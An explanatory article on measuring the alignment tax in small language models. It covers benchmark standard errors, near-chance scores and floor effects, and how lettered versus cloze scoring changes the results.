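# Why benchmark noise and near-chance scores make the alignment tax on small language models hard to measure

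## What is the alignment tax, and how is it measured?

The alignment tax is the capability a language model loses when its developers train it to be safe or to follow human preferences. If a model learns to refuse requests for help with weapons and gets worse at school mathematics during the same training, the loss in mathematics is the tax. Researchers usually estimate it by running the same benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) before and after the training and subtracting the second score from the first. The estimate is hard to trust for small models, those with about 1 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), because the tax can be smaller than the errors in the two scores.

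### From base model to safety-tuned model

A base model has only been pretrained, meaning its developers trained it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The model learns a great deal this way, but Ouyang, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Safety tuning is any later training that aims at safer or preferred behaviour. Developers mostly do it in one of three ways, or use several in sequence.

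Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further on examples of good answers. For safety, the examples pair harmful requests with refusals. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used only 1,000 such examples, repeated five times. With one of its two datasets, this cut a 32-billion-parameter model's harmful answers from 60.4% of test prompts to 0.8%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people ranking several outputs for the same prompt. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs receive a high reward, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

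Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers can train the language model directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The method measures each change against a frozen copy of the starting model.

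### The formula

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the usual definition as a difference between two scores on the same suite of general tests:

alignment tax = score before safety tuning − score after safety tuning

A model whose score falls from 45% to 42% after alignment has a tax of 3 points. If the score rises, the tax is negative and is called an alignment bonus. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used both terms early on, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They found that a prompt meant to make models helpful, honest and harmless lowered the coding scores of their smaller models and raised those of the two largest. Ouyang and colleagues applied the word "tax" to training. After RLHF, their GPT-3 models did worse than the original on two reading-comprehension tests, the commonsense test HellaSwag and French-to-English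 translation.

Researchers name and define the alignment tax in different ways. "Safety tax" is a common synonym, though Huang and colleagues coined it for a loss of reasoning ability specifically. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts the effort of implementing a safety method as part of its tax. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a comparison across languages, uses "safety cost" to mean the loss of usefulness on harmless requests. The formula measures the tax in the narrow sense, a drop in scores on general tests.

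Even in the narrow sense, "before" can mean different things. Ouyang and colleagues compared their tuned models with GPT-3 itself. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) first instruction-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA-3B, on example conversations (SFT), then measured the tax of RLHF from there. Sun and colleagues define the tax from the pretrained model, but their experiments used 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that the developers had already instruction-tuned. A tax measured from the base model, unlike one measured from an instruction-tuned model, includes whatever the model gained or lost in becoming a chatbot. Two studies can therefore correctly report different taxes for the same safety method.

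The formula also attributes the whole change in score to safety tuning. *SAVeR²* (2026) does this explicitly for reasoning models, counting any drop relative to the model before safety alignment as tax and reporting no tax if the score does not drop. But further training of almost any kind can change a benchmark score. A control run, identical to the safety run except for the safety content, would show by how much. Part of the change may also be instrument error, which comes from how the score is measured rather than from the model's capability. Sun and colleagues list benchmark sensitivity, along with data selection and optimizer settings, among the possible sources of the tax.

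### Holding safety fixed

An alignment tax figure means little unless the safety gain is reported with it. Huang and colleagues used two safety datasets: DirectRefusal, which pairs harmful questions with short, fixed reasoning and a refusal, and SafeChain, which has long chains of reasoning. To measure safety, they asked each model 1,000 harmful questions and used a moderation model to assess the answers. To measure capability, they averaged accuracy over three hard tests of mathematics and science.

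| Model (s1.1-32B) | Harmful answers | Average reasoning accuracy | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 60.4% | 63.4% | |
| After SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% | 7.1 points |
| After DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% | 30.9 points |

In the last column, SafeChain's tax is less than a quarter of DirectRefusal's, but SafeChain left the model giving harmful answers to nearly a third of the questions. Dividing each tax by the reduction in harmful answers gives about 0.24 points of accuracy lost per point of harm removed for SafeChain and 0.52 for DirectRefusal, but that assumes accuracy falls linearly as harmful answers are reduced. Nothing in the experiment supports this assumption, and the last few points of safety may well reduce accuracy more than the earlier ones.

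Lin and colleagues show that the measured tax can depend on how far alignment has progressed within a single training run. As RLHF raised the reward of their 3B model, its translation and reading comprehension scores fell steadily, while its commonsense scores rose and then fell. Someone who stopped the run early and tested only commonsense would have reported a capability gain. Lin and colleagues therefore plotted benchmark score against reward for each method and compared the curves. A fair comparison of alignment taxes likewise measures the capability each method leaves at the same level of safety.

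### The tests

Most estimates of the tax are based on a few public benchmarks, many of them multiple-choice. The chance level of a multiple-choice test is the expected score from guessing, which is 25% when there are four options and the correct answers are spread evenly among them.

MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. ARC contains science questions written for schoolchildren's standardized tests. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) divides them into two sets, and the Challenge set contains only questions that two simple word-matching programs got wrong. HellaSwag tests common sense by offering four continuations of a short passage, such as a step in a how-to article. To make it hard for machines, Zellers,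 Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, generated wrong endings with a language model and kept those that fooled a classifier, but people still pick the right ending more than 95% of the time. TruthfulQA contains questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods, and GSM8K contains school mathematics word problems.

| Benchmark | Task | Options | Chance level | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
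| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4 | 25% | about 14,000 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | mostly 4 | about 25% | 1,172 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | mostly 4 | about 25% | 2,376 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the right continuation | 4 | 25% | about 10,000 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple-choice version) | Choosing the true answer | varies by question | no single figure | 817 |
| GSM8K | Working out a number | none | close to 0% | 1,319 |

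Whether a model shows an alignment tax can depend on which benchmarks are used. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports scores on MMLU, its Chinese counterpart CMMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA at several strengths of alignment. For Llama 3.1 8B, going from strength 0 to strength 2 raised MMLU by 0.2 points, CMMLU by 0.5 and TruthfulQA by 6.8, and lowered GSM8K by 2.3. The average change is a gain of 1.3 points, but without TruthfulQA it is a loss of 0.5. Excluding TruthfulQA is reasonable because the training reward favoured honest answers, which is close to what that benchmark tests. For Qwen2.5 7B, the same change in strength lowered GSM8K by 16.7 points and MMLU by 2.1, so a study that relied on MMLU would have missed most of the loss.

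### Two ways to score one question

There are two common ways to grade a language model on a multiple-choice question. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed evaluation standard, illustrates them with an ARC-Easy question about the Earth's core. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists the options and the grader checks which letter the model gives the highest probability. In cloze scoring, the prompt leaves the options out, and the grader puts each one after the question in turn and compares the probabilities the model gives them.

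| | Lettered scoring | Cloze scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt (wording simplified) | What is the Earth's core mostly made of? A. basalt B. iron C. magma D. quartz. Answer: | What is the Earth's core mostly made of? Answer: |
| What the grader compares | The probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" | The probabilities of "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" |
| Correct if | "B" is the most probable | "iron" is the most probable, after an adjustment for length |

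The adjustment is needed because each additional word makes an answer less probable. Graders commonly divide the logarithm of the answer's probability by its number of characters. Another method compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability without it. No adjustment lets cloze scoring deal properly with an option such as "none of the above", which makes sense only when the other options are shown.

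Hendrycks and colleagues graded MMLU by answer letter from the start. Gu and colleagues hold that smaller base models need the cloze version to show what they can do, so their standard runs both formats and keeps the better score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of open models, follows the same rule. The rule is sensible for ranking base models but risky for measuring an alignment tax, because safety tuning might change which format scores higher, and the subtraction would then compare a cloze score with a letter score.

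### The standard error of a score

A benchmark contains a limited number of questions, and a different set of equally hard questions would have given a somewhat different score. This uncertainty is item sampling error. For an accuracy p measured on n questions, its usual size is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a small model scores 30% on the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,172) ≈ 0.0134, or 1.3 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the score will fall within two standard errors of the model's true accuracy, so a score of 30% is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 27% to 33%. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, the standard error at the same accuracy is only 0.4 points.

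The tax is the difference between two such scores, each with its own error. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference on ARC-Challenge would be √2 times that of a single score, or about 1.9 points, and sampling alone could produce a measured tax of 3 points. But both models answer the same questions, so part of the error cancels and the real uncertainty is usually smaller. How much smaller depends on how many questions one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

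More questions help only up to a point. Gu and colleagues cut most of the larger benchmarks in their standard to 1,000 questions, reasoning that other sources of variation, such as prompt formatting, would generally outweigh the extra precision. The formula accounts for none of those sources. It treats the trained model as given and has no term for how the model answers or for chance variation in its training run.

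### Why the tax matters for small models

Developers build models of 1 to 3 billion parameters largely for phones and other devices that must work offline. At four bits per parameter, a common level of compression, a 3B model fits on a phone at about 1.5 gigabytes. A model that runs offline cannot pass a hard question to a larger one on a server, so its user must do without any capability it loses in safety tuning. Developers still have good reason not to skip the tuning, since Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of their tuned 1.3B model to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters.

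Small models also have less accuracy to lose. A model that scores 35% on a four-option test is 10 points above guessing, so a tax of 5 points removes half of that margin. For a model that scores 80%, the same tax removes about a tenth. *Alignment Pretraining* argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method when its tax is low, so an inflated estimate could put them off a method that does no harm, while an estimate that is too low could lead them to ship a damaged model.

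Estimates of the alignment tax are least reliable for small models. These models often score near the chance level, which leaves their scores almost no room to fall. In 2020, the 2.7B version of GPT-3 got 25.9% on MMLU, where guessing gets about 25%. The answer format can also affect the score as much as safety tuning does, since lettered and cloze scoring may give the same small model quite different results. Finally, two safety runs can end with different scores even if they differ only in the training seed, the number that fixes random parts of a run such as the order of the data. Testing one model before and after a single run therefore can't show how much of the difference was random.

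## What can a score near chance reveal about a small model?

Suppose a small model scores 28% on a four-option test. Guessing alone gets 25%, so most of its right answers may be luck. A simple guessing model shows how many. It assumes that the language model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks at random among the four options on the rest:

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

If a language model knows the answers to a fraction k of four-choice questions and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score is k + 25% × (1 − k), or 25% + 0.75k. Each point of knowledge therefore adds only three quarters of a point to the score. If the model loses 10 points of knowledge to safety tuning, its score falls by only 7.5 points on average, because it now guesses on the questions it used to know and gets a quarter of them right.

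Solving for k gives (score − 25%) / 75%, which is 4% for the model that scored 28%. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on audiovisual art, reports this figure as chance-adjusted accuracy. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of microeconomic reasoning, gives one point for each right answer and, on four-option questions, deducts a third of a point for each wrong one. The result is the same, since 28 right and 72 wrong answers out of 100 give 28 − 72/3 = 4 points.

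### The floor effect

If safety tuning halves k, the share of questions this model can answer without guessing, from 4% to 2%, its score falls from 28% to 26.5%. That drop of 1.5 points is about 18 of the 1,172 questions on ARC-Challenge. The standard error of a 28% score is about 1.3 points on ARC-Challenge and 0.4 points on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions.

Near chance, subtracting one score from the other cancels very little of their error, because two independent guesses on the same question agree only by luck. Under the guessing model, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points on ARC-Challenge, which is more than the 1.5-point loss, and about 0.5 points on MMLU, roughly a third of the loss. A test would need about 6,700 questions for the expected loss to reach two standard errors.

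The same proportional damage is much easier to see in a model that knows more:

| Share known before tuning | Score before | Score after losing half | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 28% | 26.5% | 1.5 points |
| 20% | 40% | 32.5% | 7.5 points |
| 60% | 70% | 47.5% | 22.5 points |

This is the floor effect. Scores near the bottom of a test's range have little room to fall, so even severe damage looks small. If the model in the top row lost all ability to answer the questions, its score would drop by only 3 points. Correcting for guessing does not make a loss easier to detect. Dividing by 0.75 recovers the true 2-point loss from the 1.5-point fall, but it increases the standard error by the same factor.

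A small drop in score near chance can therefore represent a large loss. Alyafeai, Pieler and colleagues (2024), in *Arabic Stable LM*, tested small models on ArabicMMLU, an Arabic counterpart of MMLU, using cloze scoring. The 2.7-billion-parameter Jais model scored 39.0% as a base model and 36.1% in its chat version. Under the guessing model with four options per question, k, the share of questions answered without guessing, fell from about 19% to 15%, a loss of about a fifth. This estimate is rough, because some ArabicMMLU questions have five options and chat training may have changed how the model responds to cloze scoring.

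### When guesses are not random

Under the guessing model, a language model either has the knowledge to answer a question or guesses at random. Real models often have partial knowledge. A model that can rule out one wrong option on every four-option question, and guesses among the other three, will score 33% on average.

The options themselves can also give the answer away. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that correct answers tend to be more common in large text collections than the wrong options, so a model that simply favours familiar text could beat 25%. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports a more direct test, in which models fine-tuned on the options without the questions still did well on held-out questions. Even an older model with about 500 million parameters picked up usable cues from MMLU and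 HellaSwag. An ordinary language model without this training may exploit fewer of these cues.

If guesses succeed at rate g rather than 25%, the formula becomes score = k + (1 − k)g, so safety tuning can change the score by changing g. Suppose tuning lowers k from 4% to 2% but raises g from 25% to 27%. The score rises from 28% to about 28.5%, and a researcher would report a small alignment bonus even though the model had lost half its knowledge.

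Tempting wrong options can push scores below chance. The developers of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag chose material that misled simple programs, so a model that relies on similar surface cues can do worse than guessing, and the formula then gives a negative k. Scores far below chance usually come from a consistent error. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) compared Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 752 million parameters, with a compressed copy whose main weights take only three values. On CB, a test with three possible labels, the original scored 8.9%, although giving the most common label every time would have scored 50%. The compressed copy scored 48.2%, an apparent retention of 540%.

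Answer keys are not perfectly balanced. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found that the correct answer in MMLU was A on 22.9% of questions and D on 26.9%. In the social science subjects, the shares were 21.7% for A and 31.1% for D. A model that always picks the same letter scores that letter's share, and some models come close to doing this. The compressed model of Malik and colleagues answered "A" on 98.6% of MMLU questions and scored 22.97%. *CARTE* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge about France, reports that Luciole-1B mostly chose "B" when the prompt contained no worked examples.

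Answer-key errors matter less when a model scores near chance. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. If a model scores 28% by knowing 4% of the answers and guessing the rest, those errors would affect about a quarter of a point of what it knows. A preference for one answer letter can matter far more, since always answering A and always answering D on MMLU give scores 4 points apart, and a score of 28% is only 3 points above chance.

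### Which small models still score near chance

Whether a small model scores near chance depends on its age, the test and the scoring format. Gu and colleagues tested three models of about 1 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024, and all three scored near chance with lettered scoring. Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and TinyLlama-1.1B got between 26.2% and 26.6% on MMLU, and between 24.1% and 26.4% on ARC-Challenge. With cloze scoring, they got 31% to 34% and 31% to 39%, respectively. Size alone does not explain the low scores, since Pythia-6.7B got 25.4% on lettered MMLU while the much smaller StableLM2-1.6B got 40.4%.

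Most models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters no longer score near chance on MMLU. In tests by Gu and colleagues, three 2024 models, Gemma2-2B, Qwen2-1.5B and Llama3.2-3B, scored 53% to 58% with lettered scoring. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) lists 60.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 65.6% for Qwen2.5-3B and 70.7% for the base version of Ministral-3-3B, released in 2025. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) gives 54.5% for Phi-2, an older model with 2.7 billion parameters. Neither table gives the scoring format, but Gu and colleagues note that researchers almost always use letters on MMLU. A model at 70.7% has a k of about 61%, and losing half of that would lower its score by 23 points.

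Results are less reassuring on other tests and for models just below this size range. In *Punching Above Their Weight*, Sood and Savelka (2026) tested Qwen3 models from 2025 in both formats. The table below lists some of their results beside those of Gu and colleagues for OLMo-1B and StableLM2-1.6B. Chance is 50% on WinoGrande, in which the model fills a blank with one of two candidates.

| Model | Test | Chance | Lettered | Cloze |
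|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | MMLU | 25% | 26.6% | 33.4% |
| OLMo-1B | HellaSwag | 25% | 24.6% | 65.2% |
| StableLM2-1.6B | MMLU | 25% | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | HellaSwag | 25% | 25.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | ARC-Challenge | 25% | 27.6% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HellaSwag | 25% | 59.4% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ARC-Challenge | 25% | 73.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | WinoGrande | 50% | 51.4% | 57.1% |

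The Qwen3 and OLMo figures are not directly comparable, because Gu and colleagues put five worked examples in each prompt and Sood and Savelka used none. Within the Qwen3 rows, the 0.6-billion-parameter model is at or near chance on lettered ARC-Challenge, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model gets almost three quarters of the questions right. On lettered WinoGrande, even the larger model is within about 1.2 standard errors of chance.

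The scoring format that raises a model above chance also varies, because lettered scoring requires the model to connect its answer to a letter. OLMo-1B scores at chance on HellaSwag with letters and far above it with cloze scoring. On MMLU, Malik and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-0.8B instead did better with letters, scoring 44.7% compared with 27.0% with cloze scoring.

Small models can also score close to chance outside English. Alyafeai and colleagues found that most models with 1 to 3 billion parameters scored between 30% and 39% on cloze-scored ArabicMMLU. Qwen2-1.5B scored 30.5% on it and 56.5% on Gu and colleagues' English test, which used lettered answers, though the different formats may explain some of that gap.

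The number of options matters too. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, gives up to ten options, so guessing scores about 10%. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) reports 25.4% on MMLU-Pro for one small model that wrote out its answers. With ten options, that score gives a k of about 17%, but on MMLU it would be indistinguishable from guessing.

### Tests without options

When a model must write a program or work out a number, guessing almost never succeeds, so the floor is close to zero. In *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models*, the weakest of six models solved 2.4% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and 2.5% of the GSM8K word problems. Another model, which needed only about 1.5 gigabytes of memory, solved 48.8% of HumanEval and 53.5% of GSM8K. The "near the floor" claim is therefore true of some small models on these tests and far from true of others.

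A loss is easier to measure on a benchmark where guessing scores about zero than on one where it scores 25%. When guessing scores zero, the score equals k, so it falls by as much as k does, and lucky guesses add almost no noise. Suppose k falls from 4% to 2% on GSM8K's 1,319 questions. The score falls by 2 points, which is about three standard errors, since the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.7 points. On ARC-Challenge, which has nearly as many questions, the same loss of knowledge was smaller than the error.

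But k can be much lower when the model has to produce the whole answer. Competition mathematics is an extreme case. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination has 15 problems, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right one time in a thousand. A model that solves one problem scores 6.7%, and safety tuning can lower that score only by making the model miss that problem. A model that solves none will still score zero after safety tuning, however much damage the tuning does.

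The usual standard error is misleading when a model scores zero. For a model that solves none of the 164 HumanEval problems, the formula gives an error of 0, as if the score were certain. But a model with a true success rate of 1.8% would still fail all 164 about one time in twenty. If tuning then cut that rate to zero, the score would still be 0.

A small model may also score low because it does not put its answers in the expected format. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models for phones and laptops, says that small models often fail evaluations for this reason. The LFM2 developers wrote their own grading software to extract answers more reliably. With stricter software, safety tuning that also taught tidier formatting could raise a mathematics score without improving the model's mathematics.

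Discouraging guessing can bring the floor of a multiple-choice test closer to zero. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) discusses negative marking, in which a wrong answer loses points and the model may decline to answer. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compared six scoring schemes from education research on 31 models. Unlike a correction made after the test, negative marking can keep lucky guesses out of the data, but only if the model declines when it does not know the answer. *CARTE* included an "I don't know" option, and most of the competitive models rarely chose it.

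### Why "no loss found" is weak evidence at the floor

A finding of no loss counts as evidence only if a real loss would probably have shown up. On ARC-Challenge, a real loss probably would not show up for the model with a k of 4%. If safety tuning destroys half of the model's knowledge, the score still has about a one-in-five chance of staying level or rising. If tuning does no harm, that chance is about one in two, so a score that does not fall favours "no harm" over "half destroyed" by only about 2.5 to 1. A researcher who reports a loss only when it exceeds two standard errors would miss the damage nearly nine times in ten.

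The few losses that such a researcher did report would be exaggerated, because each would have to exceed two standard errors, or about 3.6 points. That is more than twice the expected fall of 1.5 points and more than the 3 points the model would lose if its score fell to chance.

Malik and colleagues report a case in which one test missed damage to a model. On cloze-scored MMLU, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 27.0% and its compressed copy 27.3%, so compression seemed to have done no harm. With lettered scoring, the original scored 44.7% and the copy 24.3%, even after some further training. The copy might only have lost the ability to use letters, so the researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the correct answer from the model's internal activations. The probe was right on 43.8% of questions for the original and 26.2% for the copy. Most of the knowledge that the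 probe could find in the original was therefore missing from the copy, but cloze scoring could not show the loss because the original already scored near chance. The experiment was a single run by a company's researchers and involved compression rather than safety tuning, but the same measurement problem would arise with any kind of training.

*A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) reports a more extreme example from 435 models of 51 to 124 million parameters. On a 2,000-question version of MMLU, every model scored within five questions of 24.2%. The probabilities the models gave to the answer letters differed on every question, but the most probable letter almost never changed, so any two of these models would appear equally capable. The researchers left the MMLU scores out of their results because the scores reflected only which letter the models favoured. A model with over a billion parameters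 will rarely favour one letter this consistently, but its score can be insensitive to differences in capability for the same reason.

A model that scores near chance may still have knowledge to lose. When Sood and Savelka fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on the 1,119 training questions of ARC-Challenge, its score on the test questions, which it answered by letter, rose from 27.6% to 64.0%. So few questions are unlikely to have taught the model that much science. It probably knew many of the answers already but could not express them as letters.

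## Why do lettered and cloze scoring give the same small model different scores?

A small model can have learned the fact that a multiple-choice question tests and still get the question wrong under lettered scoring, because it also has to give the answer's letter. Cloze scoring removes that step, but it compares the probabilities of phrases that differ in length and wording, so a model can lose points for reasons unrelated to what it has learned. The gap can exceed 40 points for a model of about 1 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues found that OLMo-1B scored 25.4% on ARC-Easy with lettered scoring and 68.3% with cloze scoring.

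### From the answer to its letter

To get a question right under lettered scoring, a model has to work out which option is right, find the letter printed in front of it, and give that letter a higher probability than the others. Letter binding is the ability to connect an answer to its letter. General knowledge does not help with it, because "iron" is B only in a prompt that lists it second.

Small details of the prompt can make binding harder. Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens, so the "B" in the list and the "B" after "Answer:" are different symbols to the model. Gu and colleagues put a space before each letter in the list so that the tokens match.

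When binding is weak, position preference decides the answer. A simple model shows how. Suppose the score that a language model gives each letter is the sum of two parts:

score of a letter = habit + signal

A model's score for each letter is the sum of a habit, which is how much it favours that letter whatever the question, and a signal, which only the letter of the right option receives. Suppose the habit is 1.5 for B and 0 for the other letters. If the signal is 1.0, the model answers B even when the right option is C, because B scores 1.5 and C scores 1.0. It gets 25% on a balanced four-option test, although it has detected the right option every time. If the signal rises to 2.0, it gets every question right. In a real model the signal varies from question to question, so the score changes less abruptly. But a model that scores at chance may still know a lot, and a modest improvement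 in binding options to their letters can raise its score sharply.

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such habits in *Models Know Models Best*. They tested 22 models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters, on eight benchmarks in both lettered and cloze formats. On lettered HellaSwag, without worked examples in the prompt, eight of the models scored between 25.07% and 25.28%. If those eight had guessed at random on the 10,042 questions, their scores would typically have spread over more than a full percentage point. Most likely, all eight gave the same letter almost every time.

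One of the eight, the 24-billion-parameter base version of Mistral Small, scored 81.0% with cloze scoring but 25.2% with lettered scoring on the same questions. A single worked example raised its lettered score to 74.6%. Llama 3.2 1B, also one of the eight, stayed at about 25% even with ten examples. Mistral Small apparently needed only to see the lettered format, but Llama 3.2 1B could not use it on this test.

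The prompt may be part of the problem. Gu and colleagues put the instruction "Choose the best continuation:" before the HellaSwag options. Lee and colleagues gave no such instruction and put "Completion:" after the options, which could lead a model to continue the story instead of choosing a letter. Qwen3-1.7B got 25.1% with their prompt, far below the 59.4% that Sood and Savelka measured, also without worked examples. On ARC-Challenge the difference goes the other way. Qwen3-0.6B scored near chance with letters in Sood and Savelka's tests, but Lee and colleagues measured 52.1% for its chat version and 62.8% for its base version. A near-chance lettered score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and another reasonable prompt may give a very different result.

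### Comparing the probabilities of phrases

In cloze scoring, the grader adds up the log-probabilities of each option's tokens. This sum favours short options, and how the grader corrects for length can change which option scores highest.

Suppose the question is "Which gas do plants take from the air to make sugar?" The log-probabilities below are invented for illustration. The character counts include the space before each option.

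| Option | Summed log-probability | Characters | Average per character | Log-probability without the question | PMI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oxygen | **−2.0** | 7 | −0.29 | −7.0 | 5.0 |
| carbon dioxide | −3.0 | 15 | −0.20 | −11.0 | **8.0** |
| nitrogen | −3.5 | 9 | −0.39 | −8.0 | 4.5 |
| it is impossible to say | −4.3 | 24 | **−0.18** | −7.3 | 3.0 |

The answer with the highest number in a column counts as the model's choice. "Oxygen", a short word that often appears near "plants", has the highest summed log-probability. "It is impossible to say" has the highest average per character, because the later words of a stock phrase are easy to predict from the earlier ones. Some graders divide by the number of tokens instead, which would probably give the same result here.

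PMI (pointwise mutual information) is the correction that compares an option's probability with and without the question:

PMI score = ln P(option after the question) − ln P(option after "Answer:" alone)

The question makes "carbon dioxide" about 3,000 times (e⁸) more probable but "it is impossible to say" only about 20 times (e³) more probable, because the second phrase is a fairly likely answer to any question. PMI lowers the scores of options that are likely whatever the question, so it selects the right answer in this example.

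The choice of correction matters just as much with real models. Gu and colleagues compared all four rules on 15 base models. These are the results for OLMo-1B, in percent:

| Test | Summed | Per character | Per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 26.0 | 33.0 | 38.4 | 47.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 32.9 | 34.4 | 34.7 | 38.6 |
| MMLU | 31.7 | 33.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 68.5 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 60.2 |
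| HellaSwag | 50.9 | 65.2 | 64.1 | 49.8 |

OpenBookQA has 500 four-option questions on elementary science. OLMo-1B scores either one point or more than 20 points above chance on it, depending only on how the grader calculates the score from the model's probabilities. Pythia-1B's score ranges from 20.2%, which is below chance, to 40.4%.

No scoring rule is best on every benchmark. For all 15 models, PMI gave the highest score on OpenBookQA and averaging over characters gave the highest score on HellaSwag. Gu and colleagues attribute PMI's success to the unusual wording of some options. A model that would naturally write "Bathtub" gives "Whirlpool bath" a low probability even if that is the right choice, and PMI compensates by discounting options that are probable in themselves. On HellaSwag the right answer is the most natural continuation, so this discount likely throws away useful information.

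A correction can also raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to a model's ability. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, dividing by the number of characters raised OLMo-1B's score from 51.3% to 56.0%. Gu and colleagues point out that the division favours "yes" merely because it has one more letter than "no". They therefore use the uncorrected probabilities for BoolQ, even though some models score lower that way.

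### What cloze scoring cannot handle

In cloze scoring, the model never sees the other options, so the probabilities it gives "none of the above" and "both A and B" mainly reflect how often people write those phrases after similar questions.

Some answer options don't refer to each other but still make sense only when compared. For example, an OpenBookQA question asks which of the following poison harms, and offers a tree, a robot, a house and a car. A person who sees the list can pick the tree because it is the only living thing. A model that reads the question without the list may assign more probability to "people" or "animals", and the grader then ranks four phrases that are all unlikely. Small differences in how common the phrases are can decide the result.

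The limits of cloze scoring lower the scores of models that can use letters. In tests by Gu and colleagues, Llama 3 70B got 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% with cloze scoring. Lee and colleagues also found a gap for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, which, given five worked examples, got 69.0% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 41.8% with cloze scoring. The cloze score alone would understate what the model knows.

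A hybrid format shows the model the list of options and then compares the probabilities of their full text. The first few words are enough to identify an option, so the rest of its text barely lowers its probability and length matters much less. Gu and colleagues note that hybrid scores usually fall between lettered and cloze scores, and that standard evaluations rarely use the format.

### When lettered scoring starts to work

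Gu and colleagues tested one model, OLMo-7B-0424, on MMLU in both formats throughout its pretraining. Early in training, its lettered score stayed at chance while its cloze score was already above chance. The lettered score began to rise after about 400 billion tokens of training text, then overtook the cloze score, which levelled off. The finished model scored 54.4% with letters and 42.4% with cloze scoring. Lettered scoring could not measure the model's growing knowledge until the model had learned the format.

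The figure of 400 billion tokens comes from one model with 7 billion parameters, and there is no reason to expect the same number for other models. Model size doesn't predict when letters will work either. For each base model, the table shows the number of benchmarks, out of ten, on which it scored higher with letters than with cloze scoring. Gu and colleagues included five worked examples in each prompt.

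| Model | Parameters | Benchmarks where letters scored higher (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 5 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 0 |
| DCLM-1B | 1 billion | 4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 6 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 1.6 billion | 5 |
| Gemma-2B | 2 billion | 1 |
| Gemma2-2B | 2 billion | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 5 |
| Falcon-7B | 7 billion | 0 |

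The smallest model in the table can use answer letters and the largest cannot, so the difference more likely comes from training than from size. The original OLMo-7B got 28.3% on lettered MMLU, barely above chance, while OLMo-7B-0424, a later version of the same size, got 54.4%. Their cloze scores differ by only 2 points. Within the 1–3B range, researchers have to test whether a model can use letters, because its parameter count is not enough to tell.

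Alyafeai and colleagues made Arabic Stable LM by training the finished 1.6-billion-parameter model StableLM2-1.6B on about 197 billion more tokens of Arabic and English text. Its cloze score on ArabicMMLU climbed steadily during this training, and the final base model reached 41.1%. But the model did not learn to follow the lettered format on the same test.

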